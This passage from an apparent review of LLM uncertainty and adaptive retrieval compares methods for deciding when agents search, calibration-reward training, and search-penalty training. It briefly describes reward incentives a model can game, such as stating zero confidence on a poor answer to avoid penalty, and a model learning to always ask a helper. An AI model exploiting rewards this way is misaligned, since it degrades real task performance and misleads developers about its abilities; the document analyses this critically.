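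Ranjan and colleagues tested a second judgement without the ontology. On 100 questions, it corrected only one of 400 options, whereas a gain of 4.2 points would mean about 17 corrections. If the prompt still told the model to compare the options, this is good evidence that the definitions helped. But the test is small, since 100 questions would contain only nine or ten abstentions.

Other evidence that the definitions helped is weaker. The researchers point out that 59 of the 64 corrected options had a plausible definition. But so did 30 of the 31 that stayed wrong. The model corrected 66% of the options with a plausible definition and five of the six without one. In one of those six, a search for an X-ray position returned a dental term, which the model dismissed before reaching the right answer.

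There is also a problem with the whole-question figures if they come from the same run. A rise of 9.6 points equals 96 questions, but 95 unknown options can trigger the second stage on at most 95 questions.

Confident mistakes are a larger limitation. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 gave about 225 options a wrong label, more than twice the number it labelled unknown. A wrong label doesn't trigger a lookup, so the system reconsiders it only if the model abstains on another option in the same question.

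### Letting doubt decide when to search

When the investigation is a document search, researchers call this design adaptive retrieval. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simple version in which the model searches when its confidence falls below a threshold. The method in *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) decides once whether to search, using the token probabilities of a short draft. The method in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) decides between reasoning steps, so a model can look up a fact it turns out to need halfway through.

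According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a search is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds through irrelevant or conflicting passages. Low confidence alone is therefore not enough reason to search.

Several elaborate systems try to decide well when to search. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of them with 27 general-purpose measures of uncertainty, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in three of the datasets usually need one fact, and questions in the other three need several.

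The table gives averages for each group, calculated from the published results. Mean entropy is the average uncertainty of the tokens in a draft answer. AdaptiveRAG uses a small classifier to predict whether a question needs no search, one search or several. DRAGIN monitors token probabilities as the model writes, and it can search repeatedly.

| Method | Accuracy, one fact | Model calls, searches | Accuracy, several facts | Model calls, searches |
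|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 1.0, 0 | 23.7% | 1.0, 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 1.0, 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Mean entropy | 48.7% | 1.7, 0.7 | 29.6% | 2.0, 1.0 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 47.0% | 1.8, 0.8 | 33.6% | 4.5, 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3, 2.1 | 34.0% | 5.7, 2.9 |

On questions that need one fact, mean entropy did as well as DRAGIN with less than half the model calls and a third of the searches. The differences in accuracy between the methods that search are small enough to be due to chance. A version of Rowen made the most model calls, between 53 and 80 per question, and was no more accurate than mean entropy on two of these three datasets.

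On questions that need several facts, DRAGIN was on average 4.4 points more accurate than mean entropy, which doesn't support Moskvoretskii and colleagues' description of the simple measures as comparable to the elaborate systems. Mean entropy triggered a search on nearly every one of these questions, so using it was practically the same as always searching once, but with an extra model call.

DRAGIN's advantage probably comes from searching more than once, since it was poor at judging when to search. Its AUROC for detecting whether the model already knew the answer was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to guessing, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for mean entropy. A sensible combination would use a measure that takes little compute to decide whether to search at all, and then allow several searches.

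The reported numbers of model calls may be too low for some of the simple measures. Lexical similarity, another of the best, compares several sampled answers, but its reported count is just one plus the number of searches, which seems to leave out the calls used to generate those samples.

### Newer models and the price of asking first

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence could also be used to decide when to search. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a total of 3,000 questions from the same six datasets. Each model drafted an answer with a confidence rating. If the rating was below a preset threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again.

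The F1 score in the table measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

| Policy | F1 | Tokens per question | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 529 | 0 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 1,202 | 5.0 |
| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 1,540 | 4.0 |

The confidence rule used 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but 28.2% more tokens, because most questions needed two model calls. It avoided about one search in five but used 338 more tokens per question, so it saves money only if a search costs more than roughly 1,600 tokens. That could be true of a paid database or a question to a busy expert, but probably not of a local index like the one in this test.

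The gain in F1 is also hard to credit to the confidence rule. GPT-5.5 almost never stated full confidence, so with its threshold of 1.0 it searched on 98.5% of questions. It still scored 0.016 higher than when it always searched, the same as the average gain for the three models. Skipping so few searches can't explain this gain, so it must come from differences in the prompts or between runs. Of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, two significantly favoured the confidence rule, one favoured always searching and the rest showed no significant difference.

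Stated confidence somewhat predicted which questions would benefit from a search, with an AUROC of 0.628. Always searching lowered Gemini's score on two datasets and Claude's on one, compared with never searching. An agent that could identify in advance the questions where searching would do harm would gain accuracy as well as save searches. Choosing the better of the answers with and without searching for each question, in hindsight, would have given an F1 of 0.523.

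### Rewarding honest confidence

If a model's confidence is a poor trigger for investigation, training may improve it. Xuan and colleagues developed Calibration Agentic RL to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. The model searches Wikipedia, answers a question and states its confidence q, and the reward depends on both the answer and q.

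One version of the reward subtracts a Brier penalty. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − λ × (q − c)².

With λ = 1, any answer given at zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a poor answer with zero confidence. It also has little reason to try harder, because if it accurately reports its chance p of being right, it earns p² on average, which is only 0.04 when p is 0.2. With λ = 1/3, the same attempt earns 0.15 on average.

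The researchers' own version, the margin-separated calibration reward, always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

With both β values set to 1, a right answer earns 1.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.51 at 0.3. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 0.9 and 0.09 at 0.3. The model earns most on average by stating

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

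which equals p, its true chance of being right, when the two β values are the same. If β₂ were larger, the reward would encourage the model to understate its confidence.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
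| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The full Brier penalty produced by far the best calibration but halved the accuracy. Judging by calibration alone would make the agent with this penalty look like the best in the table.

The last two rewards are closely related and performed almost identically. When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the margin-separated reward is a constant multiple of the Brier version with λ = β / (1 + β), so β = 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1/3. Any λ below 1 also guarantees that right answers receive a higher reward than wrong ones, so the important change is weakening the penalty.

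The improvement carried over to SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions that the models had not trained on. A 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.441 to 0.150, while its accuracy stayed at about 41%. Agents that used a code interpreter for mathematics improved less on hard problems. On one olympiad-style test, calibration error fell from 0.692 to 0.573.

Even after this training, the 3-billion-parameter model was far too confident on Natural Questions. Only 45.5% of its answers were right, but its average confidence was about 0.76, down from about 0.96, assuming it was overconfident throughout. The reward doesn't train the agent to search again or decline when its confidence is low, so a developer would have to add a threshold for that.

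### When a search call stands for doubt

A model's actions can also indicate its uncertainty. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) trains a model to search only when necessary, so a search call signals that the model probably can't answer correctly on its own. The search runs if a search tool is available; otherwise, the system treats the attempt as an abstention.

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiplied by a penalty for unnecessary searches. The training system compares several attempts at the same question and finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches. If that attempt used n searches and another used m, one version of the penalty multiplies the reward by 0.5^(m − n), so a correct attempt with one extra search earns half the reward.

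Suppose searching would lead to the right answer 60% of the time and halve the reward. Searching would then earn a reward of 0.3 on average, so the model should answer from memory when its chance of being right is above 0.3. The decision to search therefore works as a kind of confidence threshold, but the penalty used in training sets its level. A hospital that wanted the model to answer only when it was 90% sure couldn't get that by changing the prompt.

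The penalty for unnecessary searches has to be severe. Under a milder version from earlier work, an attempt with one unnecessary search still received about 90% of the reward, and the model searched on almost every question from Natural Questions. The strictest version gives no reward to an attempt that searches if any other attempt got the answer right without searching. Under it, Qwen2.5-3B answered 36.4% of the questions from memory, and its overall accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 59.8% under the milder penalty.

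Before this training, the researchers gave the model example attempts with a random number of searches, from zero to two. Without these examples, the model trained with the strictest penalty on HotpotQA stopped searching altogether. With them, it answered 53.3% of questions correctly, using an average of 1.1 searches per question. Search-R1 answered 56.3% correctly but used three searches.

With the search tool removed, the trained model could be compared with one that had learned directly from examples of questions it could and couldn't answer:

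| Model | Dataset | Abstained, never knew the answer | Abstained, always knew the answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, strictest penalty | Natural Questions | 85.4% | 19.3% | 57.4% |
| Direct training | Natural Questions | 84.5% | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| MASH, strictest penalty | HotpotQA | 91.2% | 30.9% | 59.9% |
| Direct training | HotpotQA | 85.9% | 12.4% | 53.1% |

The researchers labeled the questions by whether the original model had always or never answered them correctly. MASH abstained unnecessarily more often, especially on HotpotQA, but it didn't need those labels for training, and it can search for the answers it lacks. Neither model is reliable enough for serious use, since more than 40% of the answers they gave were wrong.

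Whether a model searches also depends on how good the search tool is. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always supplied the right answer, the model soon learned to ask for help every time, so its requests no longer indicated what it knew. In theory the penalty should have discouraged needless requests, but the model first found the easy strategy of always asking. A better search engine could have a similar effect, so a developer who upgrades the engine during training may no longer be able to treat search calls as a sign of doubt.

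A model's decisions to search can also be inconsistent with its stated confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with MASH, the model's calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.479, only slightly better than Search-R1's 0.528. So a model may learn to search when it is likely to be wrong and still state far too much confidence in its final answer.

### When a number hides the reason for doubt

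All these designs start from a single measure of doubt. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that one measure isn't enough for agents that interact with people. Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing could because the data is unclear. In a conversation, the same doubt can change from one kind to the other.

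Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent can still do as well as on the question. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. If the model must answer at once, it has no way to resolve the uncertainty, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model can ask which country the user means, the uncertainty becomes epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it is aleatoric again.

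Researchers disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty even when no conversation is involved. Suppose a model has ruled out every possibility except that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under one definition, because the two possibilities contradict each other completely, but close to zero under another, because only two remain.

An agent that combines self-assessment with investigation can't tell from a confidence score of 0.5 what information is missing, or whether to search for it or ask the user. PassiveQA's lists of missing facts are meant to address this practical problem.

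Kirchhof and colleagues propose research in three areas:

- **Underspecification:** detecting that the user has left out a detail or hasn't made the task clear. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous.
- **Interactive learning:** choosing follow-up questions that the user can answer, and knowing when to stop. They warn that an agent may ask out of habit because its training data contains similar questions, even when it already has the information.
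- **Output uncertainty:** telling the user which answers remain possible, why the agent can't choose between them and what would settle the matter.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't test an agent built this way. Some of its evidence is old, such as the finding that GPT-3.5 detected ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. A model's explanation of its uncertainty can also be wrong. The paper acknowledges that a model might list possibilities it has often seen in similar cases instead of the ones it is actually unsure about.

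They also accept that numbers work better when another program has to act on them, because a program can compare 0.5 with a threshold more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. An agent that combines self-assessment with investigation could therefore use a score to decide whether to investigate and an explanation to decide how to do it.
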